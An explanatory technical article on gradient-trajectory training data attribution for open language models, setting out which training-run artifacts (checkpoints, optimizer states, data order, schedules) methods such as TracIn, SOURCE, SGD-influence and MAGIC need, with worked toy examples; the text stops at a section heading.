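# Training-run artifacts that open model releases need for gradient-trajectory attribution

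## What a training run contains and what attribution asks of it

Training data attribution is the study of how particular training examples shaped a finished machine-learning model. Typically, someone sees an openly released language model repeat a false claim or a stretch of someone's code and wants to know which training documents produced the behaviour. Gradient-trajectory attribution follows the sequence of small updates that turned random weights (the model's adjustable numbers) into the finished model, and estimates what model the training run would have produced without a given example.

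The direct way to measure a document's effect on a model is to delete the document and train again. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) pointed out in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* that an exact answer takes one extra run per example, which they called demanding even for about 100 examples. With a modern language model, even one extra run takes more computation than most people have. Amber, one of the models discussed below, was trained on 1.26 trillion tokens (word pieces) using 224 GPUs that together processed about 582,000 tokens a second, so each deleted document would require another run of about 25 days. Attribution methods therefore estimate the effect, using records of the original run that the developer may not have published.

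Four projects published much more than final weights. BigScience, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers, trained the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM for 3.5 months on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government (*BLOOM*, 2022). In April 2023, the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, sixteen models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters designed for research on training itself (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). The LLM360 initiative released Amber, with 6.7 billion parameters, in December 2023 (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, *LLM360*, 2023). The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo at 1 and 7 billion parameters in February 2024 (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, *OLMo*, 2024) and described a second generation in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

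### One step of pretraining

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. For OLMo, Groeneveld and colleagues joined all the training documents end to end, with a special token after each one, cut the stream into sequences of 2,048 tokens and shuffled the sequences. One sequence can therefore hold the end of one document and the start of another. Attribution first assigns scores to sequences, so tracing a score back to a document requires a record of how the developer cut the stream.

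Each training step uses one batch of these sequences, which is 2,048 sequences (about 4 million tokens) for OLMo and 1,024 for Pythia. *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on saving training progress, splits the step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. In the forward pass, the model predicts every token of the batch, and a loss function measures the error in its predictions. The backward pass computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The update then moves the weights against the gradient. In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the size of the move is the gradient times the learning rate, a small number that follows a schedule. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, the learning rate rose over the first 5,000 steps and then fell linearly to a tenth of its peak.

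Large language models rarely train with plain SGD. Most use Adam or its variant AdamW. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave the update in this form, written here with θ for the weights, g for the batch gradient, η for the learning rate and steps counted from 0:

```
m_{t+1} = β₁ · m_t + (1 − β₁) · g_t
v_{t+1} = β₂ · v_t + (1 − β₂) · g_t²
m̂ = m_{t+1} / (1 − β₁^(t+1))        v̂ = v_{t+1} / (1 − β₂^(t+1))
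θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_t · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)
```

Every operation acts on each weight separately. The first moment, m, is a running average of past gradients, and the second moment, v, is a running average of their squares. Both start at zero, and the third line corrects for that. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ control how quickly old gradients fade. OLMo and Amber used 0.9 and 0.95, at which a gradient loses about two thirds of its weight in m after 10 steps and in v after 20. The constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), an attribution paper, prints Adam with the first moment under the square root in the denominator, which looks like a slip. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW, which adds weight decay, a slight shrinking of the weights at each step, separately from the gradient-based move.

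Since a step turns one state of the run into the next, a whole run is a chain:

```
s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, batch_t)
```

Here s_t is the state before step t and h_t is the update rule, which has a subscript because the learning rate changes from step to step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) write training in essentially this way in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. Each Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps, or roughly 2.1 million tokens a step. If the steps are deterministic, anyone who has one early state, the update rule and the later batches can recompute every later state. Engstrom and colleagues rely on this to avoid storing all the states.

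### The training state, item by item

The training state is everything that the next update reads:

- The weights, in the precision in which the optimizer updates them. OLMo and Amber both computed with 16-bit numbers but kept the weights themselves in full precision, so a 16-bit weight file is a rounded copy of what the next step read.
- The optimizer state, which for Adam means m and v. Each has one entry per weight, so together they take twice the space of the weights, as *LLMTailor* (2026) notes.
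- The step number. It fixes the learning rate through the schedule, and the powers of β₁ and β₂ in Adam's correction.
- The position in the data, which means something only together with the data order, the exact sequence in which batches entered the run.
- The random-number state, which decides, for instance, which units the run switches off at a given step if it uses dropout (the random disabling of units during training).

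According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), the weights and the moments stay fixed through the forward and backward passes and change only in the update, so a run has one well-defined state per step. Other settings stay the same for the whole run and belong to h_t: the decay rates, ε, the weight decay, the learning-rate schedule and any gradient clipping, which caps the length of the gradient vector. Optimizers can also divide the weights into groups, each with its own learning rate and weight decay, so a single published figure for either may not describe the whole model.

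Papers on saving and restarting training runs give nearly the same list. *FastPersist* (2024) includes the model parameters, the optimizer's values, the data-loading iterator and the learning-rate schedule. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes a scheduler that rolls training back when the loss diverges, gives a longer list: weights, optimizer state, scheduler state, the bookkeeping for 16-bit arithmetic, each process's random-number state and the data-loader position. In one test, *SOLAR* forced an eightfold jump in the learning rate and then restored the saved state. The resumed run matched the undisturbed one to within 3 × 10⁻⁷ and drew identical samples. This is good evidence that the list is complete at a modest scale, but the paper's largest experiment used 32 GPUs, and small differences in arithmetic from run to run are presumably harder to rule out on the 224 that trained Amber.

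### The effect of leaving one example out

Suppose an example z entered training at step τ. The trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect of z on a test item q is the final model's loss on q without z in that batch minus its loss on q with z, with everything else in the run unchanged, including the starting weights, later batches and learning rates. A positive value means that z lowered the loss on q. Hara and colleagues defined the underlying difference in model weights in 2019 and called it SGD-influence. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, gave the loss version its present name. In both definitions, deleting z does not change the weight given to the other examples in the batch.

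The definition concerns one run, and Ilyas and Engstrom argue that this is what someone studying a particular model needs. Training again on the same data with a different seed gives a different model, so an average over such runs describes the learning algorithm but doesn't establish what happened in the released model. The average is sometimes more useful, as when a developer is deciding whether to keep a data source for the next model. Ilyas and Engstrom accept this and propose averaging single-run results over several seeds in that case. For someone asking why a released model repeats a false claim, the single run seems the better target.

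The influence function, the older standard tool, uses only the final model. Wang and colleagues point out that it therefore gives two identical copies of a document the same score, regardless of when each appeared in training. Large language models are often trained on each sequence only once, so when a sequence appears can matter a good deal.

The first-order formula for the effect comes from Hara and colleagues, and its derivation is short. Dropping z at step τ leaves the weights off by η_τ times z's gradient. From then on both runs see the same batches from slightly different weights, so their gradients differ slightly too. To first order, that difference in gradients is the Hessian H_k (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on batch k) times the gap in weights. Each later step therefore multiplies the gap by (I − η_k H_k), where I is the identity matrix. A dot product with the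 test gradient at the end converts the gap in weights into a change in loss:

```
effect of z on q ≈ η_τ · ∇ℓ(θ_T, q)ᵀ · (I − η_{T−1} H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{τ+1} H_{τ+1}) · ∇ℓ(θ_τ, z)
```

The matrices stand in the order of the steps, latest first, and reordering them would in general change the product. This is the form for a run that sums gradients over the batch, as Wang and colleagues write it. Hara and colleagues average instead, in which case both z's gradient and each H_k carry a division by the batch size, 2,048 in OLMo's case. Each symbol comes from a different part of the run's records:

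| Symbol | Meaning | Artifact that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| ∇ℓ(θ_T, q) | Gradient of the test loss at the end of training | Final weights |
| τ | Step at which z entered the run | Data order |
| ∇ℓ(θ_τ, z) | Gradient of z at that step | Weights saved at step τ, and the exact tokens of z |
| η_τ, η_k | Learning rate at each step | Learning-rate schedule |
| H_k | Curvature of the loss on batch k | Weights at every later step, and every sequence in every later batch |

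An ordinary open-weights release supplies only one item in the table, the test gradient. The procedure of Hara and colleagues saves the batch indices, the learning rate and the weights at every step, then works backwards from the last step. It needs only the product of H_k with a vector, so it never writes out the full matrix, which would have as many rows and columns as the model has weights.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of such methods by origin. It treats the batches and the learning-rate schedule as easy to get right because one can replay the recorded training log. That is true for the team that ran the training, but everyone else has the log only if the team published it.

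### A worked example

A model with one weight illustrates the whole formula. Its loss on an example x is ½(θ − x)², so the gradient is θ − x and the second derivative is always 1. Training starts at θ = 0 and uses plain SGD with learning rate 0.5 and one example per batch, in the order 4, 0, 2.

The first step moves θ from 0 to 2, halfway to the 4. The second moves it halfway to 0, to 1, and the third moves it halfway to 2, to 1.5. Without the 4, θ stays at 0 through the first two steps and the third moves it to 1, so dropping the 4 changes the final weight by −0.5. The formula gives the same result. The learning rate is 0.5, the gradient of the 4 at the start is −4, and each of the two later steps contributes a factor of (1 − 0.5), so the change is 0.5 × (−4) × (1 − 0.5)² = −0.5.

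| Run | Final θ | Final θ without the 4 | Change | Change if one ignores later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 4, 0, 2; learning rate 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Order 0, 2, 4; learning rate 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Order 4, 0, 2; learning rate 0.5, then 0.25 | 1.625 | 0.5 | −1.125 | −2 |

All the rows use the same three examples and the same starting weight. Moving the 4 from first to last triples its effect, because no later step reduces it. Lowering the learning rate after the first step more than doubles the effect of an early 4, because each later step then removes only a quarter of the gap. The last column leaves out the product over later steps, as some widely used methods do for simplicity. This makes the estimated effect wrong by a factor of four in the first row and reverses the ranking, so that the 4 looks more influential when it comes first than when it comes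 last.

In a neural network the curvature varies, and where it is negative a later step enlarges the gap. Wang and colleagues estimated how an example's influence depends on its position in training, using the 410-million-parameter Pythia architecture trained on 1% of its usual text collection. The estimates were high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and rising again towards the end. These are averages of an approximation to the formula above, not of results from actual retraining, but the early peak would not appear if the influence of old examples simply faded.

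In the toy model, the formula gave the exact change in θ only because the second derivative is constant, and its estimate of the change in loss was still inexact. For a test item at 3, dropping the 4 from the first run raises the loss from 1.125 to 2, a change of 0.875, but multiplying the test gradient of −1.5 by the shift of −0.5 gives 0.75. In real networks, the larger problem is estimating the shift in the weights. Deng and colleagues found that once the formula matched the optimizer, inaccuracy in that estimate accounted for the overwhelming majority of the remaining error. This inaccuracy grows with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps. On a small image classifier, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.786 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 0.205 at 10⁻³. Wang and colleagues prove an error bound that does not grow with the length of the run, assuming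 that longer runs use proportionately smaller peak learning rates. It is unclear how far this bound applies to a run of 143,000 steps, and a complete set of artifacts would not settle that.

The formula also assumes SGD, while Pythia trained with Adam and OLMo and Amber with AdamW. Adam changes even the first step of the toy run. The gradient of −4 gives m̂ = −4 and √v̂ = 4, a ratio of −1, so θ moves from 0 to 0.5 instead of 2. An example of 40 in place of the 4 would have moved it by the same amount. After that step, m and v retain the gradient and affect later updates, so an example's effect travels through the moments as well as the weights. Deng and colleagues therefore propagate the perturbation through all three, which means a faithful calculation also needs the optimizer state at every step.

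## What each attribution method needs as input

The leave-one-out formula requires the weights at every training step and, for models trained with Adam, both moment estimates at every step. Attribution methods differ mainly in how much of this record they need and what they assume about the rest. They range from using a few saved weight files to rebuilding the whole run.

### Checkpoint-gradient sums: TracIn

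Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which credits a training example with whatever happened to the test loss at the steps that used it. In its idealised form the score is a plain sum of loss changes:

```
TracInIdeal(z, q) = Σ over steps t that used z:  ℓ(θ_t, q) − ℓ(θ_{t+1}, q)
```

If each step uses a single example, every change in the loss belongs to exactly one example, so the scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the loss on q over the run. Larger batches break this bookkeeping. The examples in a batch move the weights together, and Pruthi and colleagues see no obvious way to divide the result among them. A first-order estimate of the change does divide, since the batch gradient is an average with one term per example:

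```
TracIn(z, q) = Σ over steps t whose batch contained z:  (η_t / b) · ∇ℓ(θ_t, q) · ∇ℓ(θ_t, z)
```

Here b is the batch size. The dot product is large and positive when an update that lowers the loss on z would also lower the loss on q. On a 240,000-weight classifier of handwritten digits, the estimated change in test loss at a step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change.

Both forms need the weights at every step that used z. The practical form, TracInCP, needs only k checkpoints:

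```
TracInCP(z, q) = Σ over checkpoints i = 1 … k:  η_i · ∇ℓ(θ_{t_i}, z) · ∇ℓ(θ_{t_i}, q)
```

At each checkpoint, the method computes the gradients of the loss on a training example z and a query q, takes their dot product and multiplies it by the learning rate. It needs weights-only checkpoints, the learning rate at each one and the tokens of z. The learning rates may be optional, because giving every checkpoint equal weight produced similar results in a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs.

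The derivation assumes that the run visits each example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints and that the learning rate stays constant between them. An image classifier that makes hundreds of passes over its data can come close to this. A language model trained in a single pass uses each sequence once, so all but one of the k terms describe parts of training in which z played no role. Pruthi and colleagues also interpret the sum as an estimate of the influence z would have had if the run had visited it at each of the checkpoints, which makes sense even for text outside the training set. This hypothetical interpretation seems the right one for a single-pass model. Someone who also had the data order could keep only the term for the first checkpoint after the run used z, which is the approximation the derivation makes.

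The choice of checkpoints also affects accuracy. On the digit classifier, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the every-step scores than those from the last checkpoint, and checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling fast did better than the same number of evenly spaced ones. Late in training the loss flattens and its gradients shrink, so late checkpoints add little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also warns that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

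The main evidence for TracIn in the original paper comes from finding mislabelled images. Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels to plausible wrong ones, trained a classifier, and ranked the images by each one's influence on its own loss, using nine checkpoints and only the last layer of the network. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for both influence functions and another method. This shows that the scores pick out oddities in the data, but not whether they predict the effect of deleting data and retraining. The one-weight model shows how much the scores can differ from that effect. In the run on 4, 0, 2 at learning rate 0.5, with a test item at 3, the test loss starts at 4.5 and goes to 0.5, 2 and then 1.125.

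| Example | True leave-one-out effect | Unrolled formula | Idealised TracIn | TracIn, gradients at every step | TracInCP, final checkpoint only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (step 1) | 0.875 | 0.75 | 4 | 6 | 1.875 |
| 0 (step 2) | −0.625 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −1 | −1.125 |
| 2 (step 3) | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.375 |

The idealised scores add up to 3.375, exactly the fall in the test loss. But the 4 and the 2 matter equally to the final model, and every version of TracIn gives the 4 a score more than four times as high. It credits the 4 with moving the weight from 0 to 2, although the next two steps undid most of that move. Pruthi and colleagues defend this approach using near-duplicates as an example. Deleting one of two copies may change almost nothing, so both get leave-one-out scores near zero, while TracIn credits both. That is a fair reason to use TracIn, but its scores do not estimate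 what the model would be like without the document.

### Optimizer-aware scores at a checkpoint

The TracIn formulas assume plain SGD. Pruthi and colleagues note that other optimizers call for a different formula, although they expected the checkpoint version to keep its form. With Adam the change is easy to work out from the update rule. The gradient of z enters the first moment with weight 1 − β₁, which is 0.1 at the usual setting, and goes on pushing the weights at later steps with weights of 0.09, 0.081 and so on. These add up to 1. If the second moment and the learning rate barely change over those few dozen steps, the total push from z is its gradient divided, entry by entry, by the same denominator that Adam uses:

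```
score(z, q) = η_t · ∇ℓ(θ_t, q) · [ ∇ℓ(θ_t, z) / (√v̂_t + ε) ]
```

This is the checkpoint dot product with Adam's scaling, up to a constant for the batch size. The scaling can completely change the ranking of training examples, because a weight with a small v̂ moves a long way in response to a small gradient. The formula needs v from the same step as the weights, so a weights-only checkpoint isn't enough. It also omits the effect of z on v, which AdamW-influence (Deng and colleagues) includes.

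### SOURCE: a few checkpoints and segment averages

TracIn drops the product over later steps. SOURCE, the method introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), keeps the product but replaces its thousands of factors with a few averages. It also estimates an example's average effect over runs that draw their batches at random, rather than its effect on a single run, which can be noisy.

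1. Divide the run into L segments. A segment can be a real stage of training, such as a phase on different data, or simply a stretch over which gradients and curvature look steady.
2. For each segment, count its steps K and average its learning rate. Then average the curvature matrix H and the gradient of z over the checkpoints in the segment.
3. Compute S, the fraction of an earlier shift in the weights that survives the segment, and r, the shift that z itself causes within the segment.
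4. Carry each segment's r through the S of every later segment, add up the results and take the dot product with the test gradient at the end.

With bars for averages and N for the number of training examples, the formulas are:

```
S̄_ℓ = exp(−η̄_ℓ K_ℓ H̄_ℓ)
r̄_ℓ = (1/N) · (I − S̄_ℓ) · H̄_ℓ⁻¹ · ḡ_ℓ
score(z, q) = ∇ℓ(θ_T, q)ᵀ · Σ_ℓ  S̄_L ⋯ S̄_{ℓ+1} · r̄_ℓ
```

The exponential approximates multiplying by (I − η̄H̄) once for every step in the segment, so shifts shrink faster along directions of higher curvature. With an average learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, a shift along a direction of curvature 1 shrinks by a factor of more than 20,000, while a shift along a direction of curvature 0.01 keeps about 90% of its size. The formula for r behaves almost exactly like the ordinary influence function, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a curvature matrix after adding a small damping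 constant to the matrix. People usually tune that constant by hand, but here it is 1/(η̄K), so an influence function is roughly SOURCE with one segment.

Bae and colleagues' method needs a few checkpoints (six in their experiments), the learning-rate schedule, the number of steps in each segment of training, and enough training data to estimate curvature. It does not need the step at which z, the training example being scored, was used. If training had distinct stages, the method also needs the stage z belonged to, and it can then score an example from an early stage by its effect after all the later ones. An appendix extends the derivation to optimizers that rescale gradients.

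Because the score averages over random orderings, it cannot distinguish a sequence that entered in the first week of pretraining from one that entered in the last, unless a segment boundary separates them. The method also approximates curvature with EK-FAC, which is built on a matrix that never has negative curvature. Bae and colleagues chose this matrix partly for numerical stability, but it means that S can only shrink a shift, so the calculation cannot represent an example whose effect grows during later training.

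Bae and colleagues report that SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods did, especially for models that had not converged or were trained in several stages. Their largest model had 120 million weights. SOURCE takes C times as much computation as an influence function, where C is the number of checkpoints. A variant that first averages the weights within each segment takes L times as much, where L is the number of segments.

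### SGD-influence: every step, in reverse

The method that Hara and colleagues built on the leave-one-out formula makes no such averages. One backward pass over the saved batches, learning rates and weights scores all the training examples for one test item:

```
u = ∇ℓ(θ_T, q)
for t = T−1, …, 0:
    for each example z in batch t:
        score(z) += (η_t / b) · u · ∇ℓ(θ_t, z)
    u = u − η_t · H_t u
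```

The vector u starts as the test gradient and measures how much a small shift in the weights at step t would change the final test loss. In the one-weight run, it starts at −1.5. The last step used the 2, whose gradient was −1, so the 2 scores 0.5 × (−1.5) × (−1) = 0.75. Then u halves to −0.75, and the 0, with a gradient of 2, scores −0.75. Then u halves again to −0.375, and the 4, with a gradient of −4, scores 0.75. One sweep produces all of these scores, which match the unrolled column of the table above. If an example appears in several epochs, the sweep adds up its contributions.

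The sweep computes H_t u from all of batch t, so it needs the text of every batch from the end of training back to the earliest example of interest, even if the user cares about only one document. Each new test item also needs a new sweep, but Wang and colleagues' data value embedding approximates the curvature so that one sweep serves any number of test items.

According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model on which anyone had done exact unrolling by 2024 had 300,000 weights. For larger models, Hara and colleagues suggested covering only the last epoch, which rules out questions about early data. Another method, Hydra, avoids the curvature products by setting H_t to zero, but Bae and colleagues found that an accurate curvature estimate matters for good results. For non-convex losses, the error bound that Hara and colleagues proved contains an exponential in the square root of the number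 of steps, even with a learning rate that shrinks as runs get longer. That bound is a worst case, and their comparison with actual retraining gives little evidence of how fast the error grows in practice, because it used 200 training examples and, for the neural network, two layers of eight units.

SGD-influence estimates the effect of removing z while holding the later batches fixed. This is correct for pretraining on a fixed corpus, but Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, shows that the estimate can have the wrong sign when a model's behaviour determines its later training data, as in reinforcement learning.

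### In-Run Data Shapley: scores that exist only while training runs

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a total payoff among players according to what each adds to every possible group of the others. Applying it directly to training data would require a training run for every subset of the dataset. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) instead adds to each example's score at every update of a single run.

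With plain SGD, one step lowers the loss on a validation item q, to first order, by a sum with one term for each example in the batch. Each example's Shapley value is its own term in that sum, so the step adds (η_t/b) · ∇ℓ(θ_t, q) · ∇ℓ(θ_t, z) to the score of each example z in the batch. This is the same as the every-step TracIn formula. Interactions between examples in the same batch appear only at second order.

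The method differs from the others in computing its scores during training. At step t, the training program already holds the weights θ_t and is computing gradients for the batch, so the extra work is small. The update then overwrites the weights, and the gradients are discarded. A released checkpoint provides only one θ_t out of hundreds or thousands. Computing the scores later requires every θ_t and its batch, which means repeating the run. The scores also depend on the run's batch order and randomness, so a repeat in a different order would produce scores for a different model.

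In-Run Data Shapley also needs its validation data before training starts, as Wang and colleagues point out. A developer could compute and publish the scores, but they would cover only test items chosen in advance, not a false claim that someone notices a year after release. Scoring a new test item for a released model therefore requires an exact repeat of training. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) adds that the original method is built for SGD and does not extend directly to Adam, which rules out its direct use on most large language models.

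### MAGIC and REPLAY: differentiating the whole run

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, treats the whole training run as a function of weights on the training examples. Each example i has a weight w_i that multiplies its loss, where 1 means ordinary training and 0 means deletion. If the initial model parameters, the data order and every other random choice are fixed, the final test loss is a function f(w) of these example weights. Ilyas and Engstrom call this the single-model setting. Fixing these choices removes the variation between runs that no attribution method could trace to the data.

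MAGIC then approximates f by a straight line around ordinary training, where all the weights equal 1. The slope of the line is the metagradient β, which has one entry per training example, and deleting a set of examples changes the predicted loss by minus the sum of their entries. A positive entry therefore marks a harmful example, the reverse of the sign convention for the leave-one-out effect. To obtain β, the method walks backwards through the run:

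```
Δ_T = gradient of the test loss with respect to the final state s_T
for t = T−1, …, 0:
    load the state s_t and the batch B_t
    β_t = gradient of [ h_t(s_t, w) · Δ_{t+1} ] with respect to w
    Δ_t = gradient of [ h_t(s_t, w) · Δ_{t+1} ] with respect to s_t
β = β_0 + β_1 + … + β_{T−1}
```

This generalizes the SGD-influence sweep, with Δ replacing u. The state s_t contains Adam's moments as well as the weights, and h_t is the update the run used. Automatic differentiation computes both gradients at each step, so nobody has to derive a formula for each optimizer or approximate the curvature.

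Loading s_t at every step is the difficult part. Engstrom and colleagues note that differentiating straight through training while storing every intermediate result would take terabytes even for a digit classifier. Saving only the states takes less storage but still requires one full state per step. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recomputes the rest by re-running deterministic training from them. In the simplest scheme, a program saves every other state and recomputes the missing ones as the sweep reaches them, which halves the storage but adds T/2 steps.

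REPLAY applies this idea repeatedly. It splits the run into k segments, trains through them once and saves only the state at the start of each. It then does the same with the last segment, and keeps subdividing until it holds k consecutive states. It differentiates back through those, deletes them and moves to the stretch just before. It stores on the order of k · log_k T states at a time and takes about T · log_k T extra training steps in total. For a run of 143,000 steps, the length of Pythia's, k = 10 requires roughly 50 stored states and five extra runs' worth of steps, while k = 53 requires about 160 states and three extra runs. Each state is three times the size of the weights.

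In practice, according to Ilyas and Engstrom, each test item takes three to five times as much compute as the original training. That was 15 minutes on one GPU for a small image classifier. For Amber, it would be 75 to 125 days per test item on the 224 GPUs used to train it.

Attribution by replay needs a starting state, every batch in order, the complete update rule with its learning rates, and training that gives the same result each time. Engstrom and colleagues fix the data order, any random data augmentation and all other randomness. If a re-run drifts, the method differentiates through states that the released model never passed through. Saved checkpoints are not strictly necessary, but they let someone replaying the run check it against the original and start partway through.

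MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight should change the slope only a little. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often produce infinite metagradients, and they modify the routines to avoid this. Adam is one cause, because the derivative of √v grows without limit as v approaches zero. The usual remedy is to add a small constant inside the square root, but someone attributing a released run can't do this afterward, because changing the optimizer would mean studying a different run. Ilyas and Engstrom also suggest starting attribution a few hundred steps into training, which leaves the earliest data without scores.

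### How well MAGIC predicts retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They removed random subsets of the training data, one subset at a time, retrained the model, and computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual test losses. A score of 1 means perfect ordering and 0 means chance. For a ResNet-9, a small image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data removed at a time, MAGIC scored 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instruction data, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than random guessing. MAGIC's scores fell as the removed fraction rose towards 20%, because its linear approximation is accurate only for small changes to the training data.

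Part of the gap arises because the competing methods predict the average over many possible runs, while the test used a single run with its randomness fixed. They therefore could not predict effects specific to that run. A more serious limitation is that the language-model tests covered only fine-tuning, which starts from an already trained model. The Gemma test trained only small matrices added to the existing weights (LoRA). Neither result shows that the method can trace an example's influence through a whole pretraining run.

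In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on an even mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic consisted of worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal descriptions of a calculation, and the same calculation as computer code. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test set had 200 add-then-multiply problems, and models trained without the arithmetic data solved none of them. The unit of attribution was a block of 512 tokens.

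Over the full 30,518-step run of the 86-million-parameter model, the size of Δ grew by 0.4 to 0.5% with each step backwards, and 44.7% of the block scores came out infinite or undefined. At that rate, a value starting near 1 exceeds the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold after roughly 18,000 to 22,000 steps. Pythia's run had about seven times that many steps. Lee and colleagues then capped the size of Δ during the backward sweep without changing the training. Every score became finite, but the LDS was 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. With 12 removal subsets each, neither differs reliably from chance.

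Number formats are only part of the problem. Capping Δ shrinks the scores of early blocks relative to late ones, which distorts the ranking. Even without the cap, an exact slope can poorly predict the effect of deleting a block, because the slope may hold only for tiny changes in an example's weight, and training magnifies the deletion over thousands of steps. The experiments used one software implementation and did not settle whether another optimizer or another treatment of the backward sweep would work over a full run.

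Lee and colleagues got a very different result with short windows, where they continued training from a saved checkpoint for 100 steps on new blocks and attributed only those steps. They did this at four points for the 152-million-parameter model, chosen by how many of the 200 test problems the model could already solve. For each window, they retrained 48 times, removing 1% of the blocks each time.

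| Starting step | Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 1,510 | 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
| 2,114 | 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
| 2,718 | 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
| 4,530 | 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

The lowest value came where the skill was first appearing. The LDS also fell as the windows got longer. On the smaller model with 256 blocks per step, it was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. Batch size varied along with window length across most of these tests, so the paper doesn't attribute the drop to either one. A planned SOURCE run passed a 24-hour limit while still on its first segment, so MAGIC was instead compared with the simplest checkpoint-gradient score, the dot product of training and test gradients at each window's starting checkpoint. This score reached an LDS of up to 0.21, against 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC on the same removals. Its rankings looked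 reasonable, with arithmetic among the helpful blocks and web text among the harmful ones, but they failed to predict the effects of retraining.

These windows were fresh continuations that used blocks the main run had not yet reached, in larger batches and with their own learning rate. The high scores show that MAGIC works over 100 steps from a realistic starting state, but they do not cover any step of the main run. Attributing the main run's steps for a released model would require the developer's own batches.

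The comparison across runs is the most relevant to releases. Lee and colleagues scored identical blocks in four windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or the constant inside Adam's square root. Block rankings from any two windows had a rank correlation between −0.01 and 0.09, and rankings from different seeds agreed no better. Patterns across whole families did carry over. Worked examples and single facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the corpus, and about as overrepresented among the most harmful 5%, while web text was less than a quarter as common as in the corpus. Deleting whole families supported this pattern. After eight epochs of continued training without worked examples, the model solved none of the test problems, compared with an average of 148 after deleting random blocks instead. Removing single facts lowered the average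 to 126.

This is expected in the single-model setting, where each score describes one run. It also means that nobody can find out which documents shaped a released model by training a similar model with a different seed and scoring that one instead. The similar model might still show which kinds of data mattered. The evidence comes from small models learning one arithmetic task, so the figures may not carry over to larger models, but a rank correlation below 0.1 could rise considerably and still be too low to identify individual documents.

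### Five analyses and what each requires

For judging a release, these methods reduce to five kinds of analysis.

TracInCP sums the dot products of training and test gradients across checkpoints, weighting each by the learning rate. In addition to TracInCP's inputs, SOURCE needs only the step counts and a sample of training data to estimate the curvature. Optimizer-aware scores at a checkpoint include Adam's scaling in the dot product.

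Unrolled attribution over a window tracks an example's effect through a limited number of updates, as in the 100-step tests, and measures it after the last one. The program can store or recompute every state in a short window, so the method needs one full-state checkpoint from the start of the window and the batches that followed. Exact replay with metagradients tracks the effect to the released weights, and the re-run must reproduce the original states. Computing In-Run Data Shapley after training has the same requirements.

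To retrain from a checkpoint with data removed, one resumes training without some documents and compares the result with a control run that keeps them. This uses no attribution formula. Lee and colleagues checked their scores this way, resuming from the stored optimizer state with the batches in the same order. The checkpoint must come from before the documents entered training, because a later one already contains their effect, and finding it requires the data order. If the control run fails to reproduce the released model, the comparison still measures a real effect, but on the control model rather than the released one. Each set of documents needs its own run.

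Every method except the checkpoint-gradient sums also needs the optimizer's fixed settings. The optimizer-aware score uses β₂ and ε, and the last three analyses need the complete update rule, including weight decay and gradient clipping.

| Analysis | Weights | Optimizer state | Learning rate | Training sequences | Data order | Deterministic re-running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint-gradient sums | Several checkpoints | No | At each checkpoint; equal weights may do | Only those to be scored | No, except to tell when a sequence entered | No |
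| Optimizer-aware scores at a checkpoint | The checkpoint | Yes, from the same step | Only to combine several checkpoints | Only those to be scored | No, except to tell when a sequence entered | No |
| Unrolled attribution over a window | At the start of the window | Yes, at the start of the window | At every step in the window | Every batch in the window | Yes, for the window | Only to match the original steps or to recompute states |
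| Exact replay with metagradients | At the start of the replay | Yes, at the start of the replay | At every step to the end | Every batch to the end | Yes, to the end | Yes, as far as the released weights |
| Retraining from a checkpoint with data removed | At a checkpoint before the data entered | Yes, from the same step | At every later step | Every later batch | Yes, to the end | Only to tie the result to the released model |

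## Intermediate checkpoints and optimizer states

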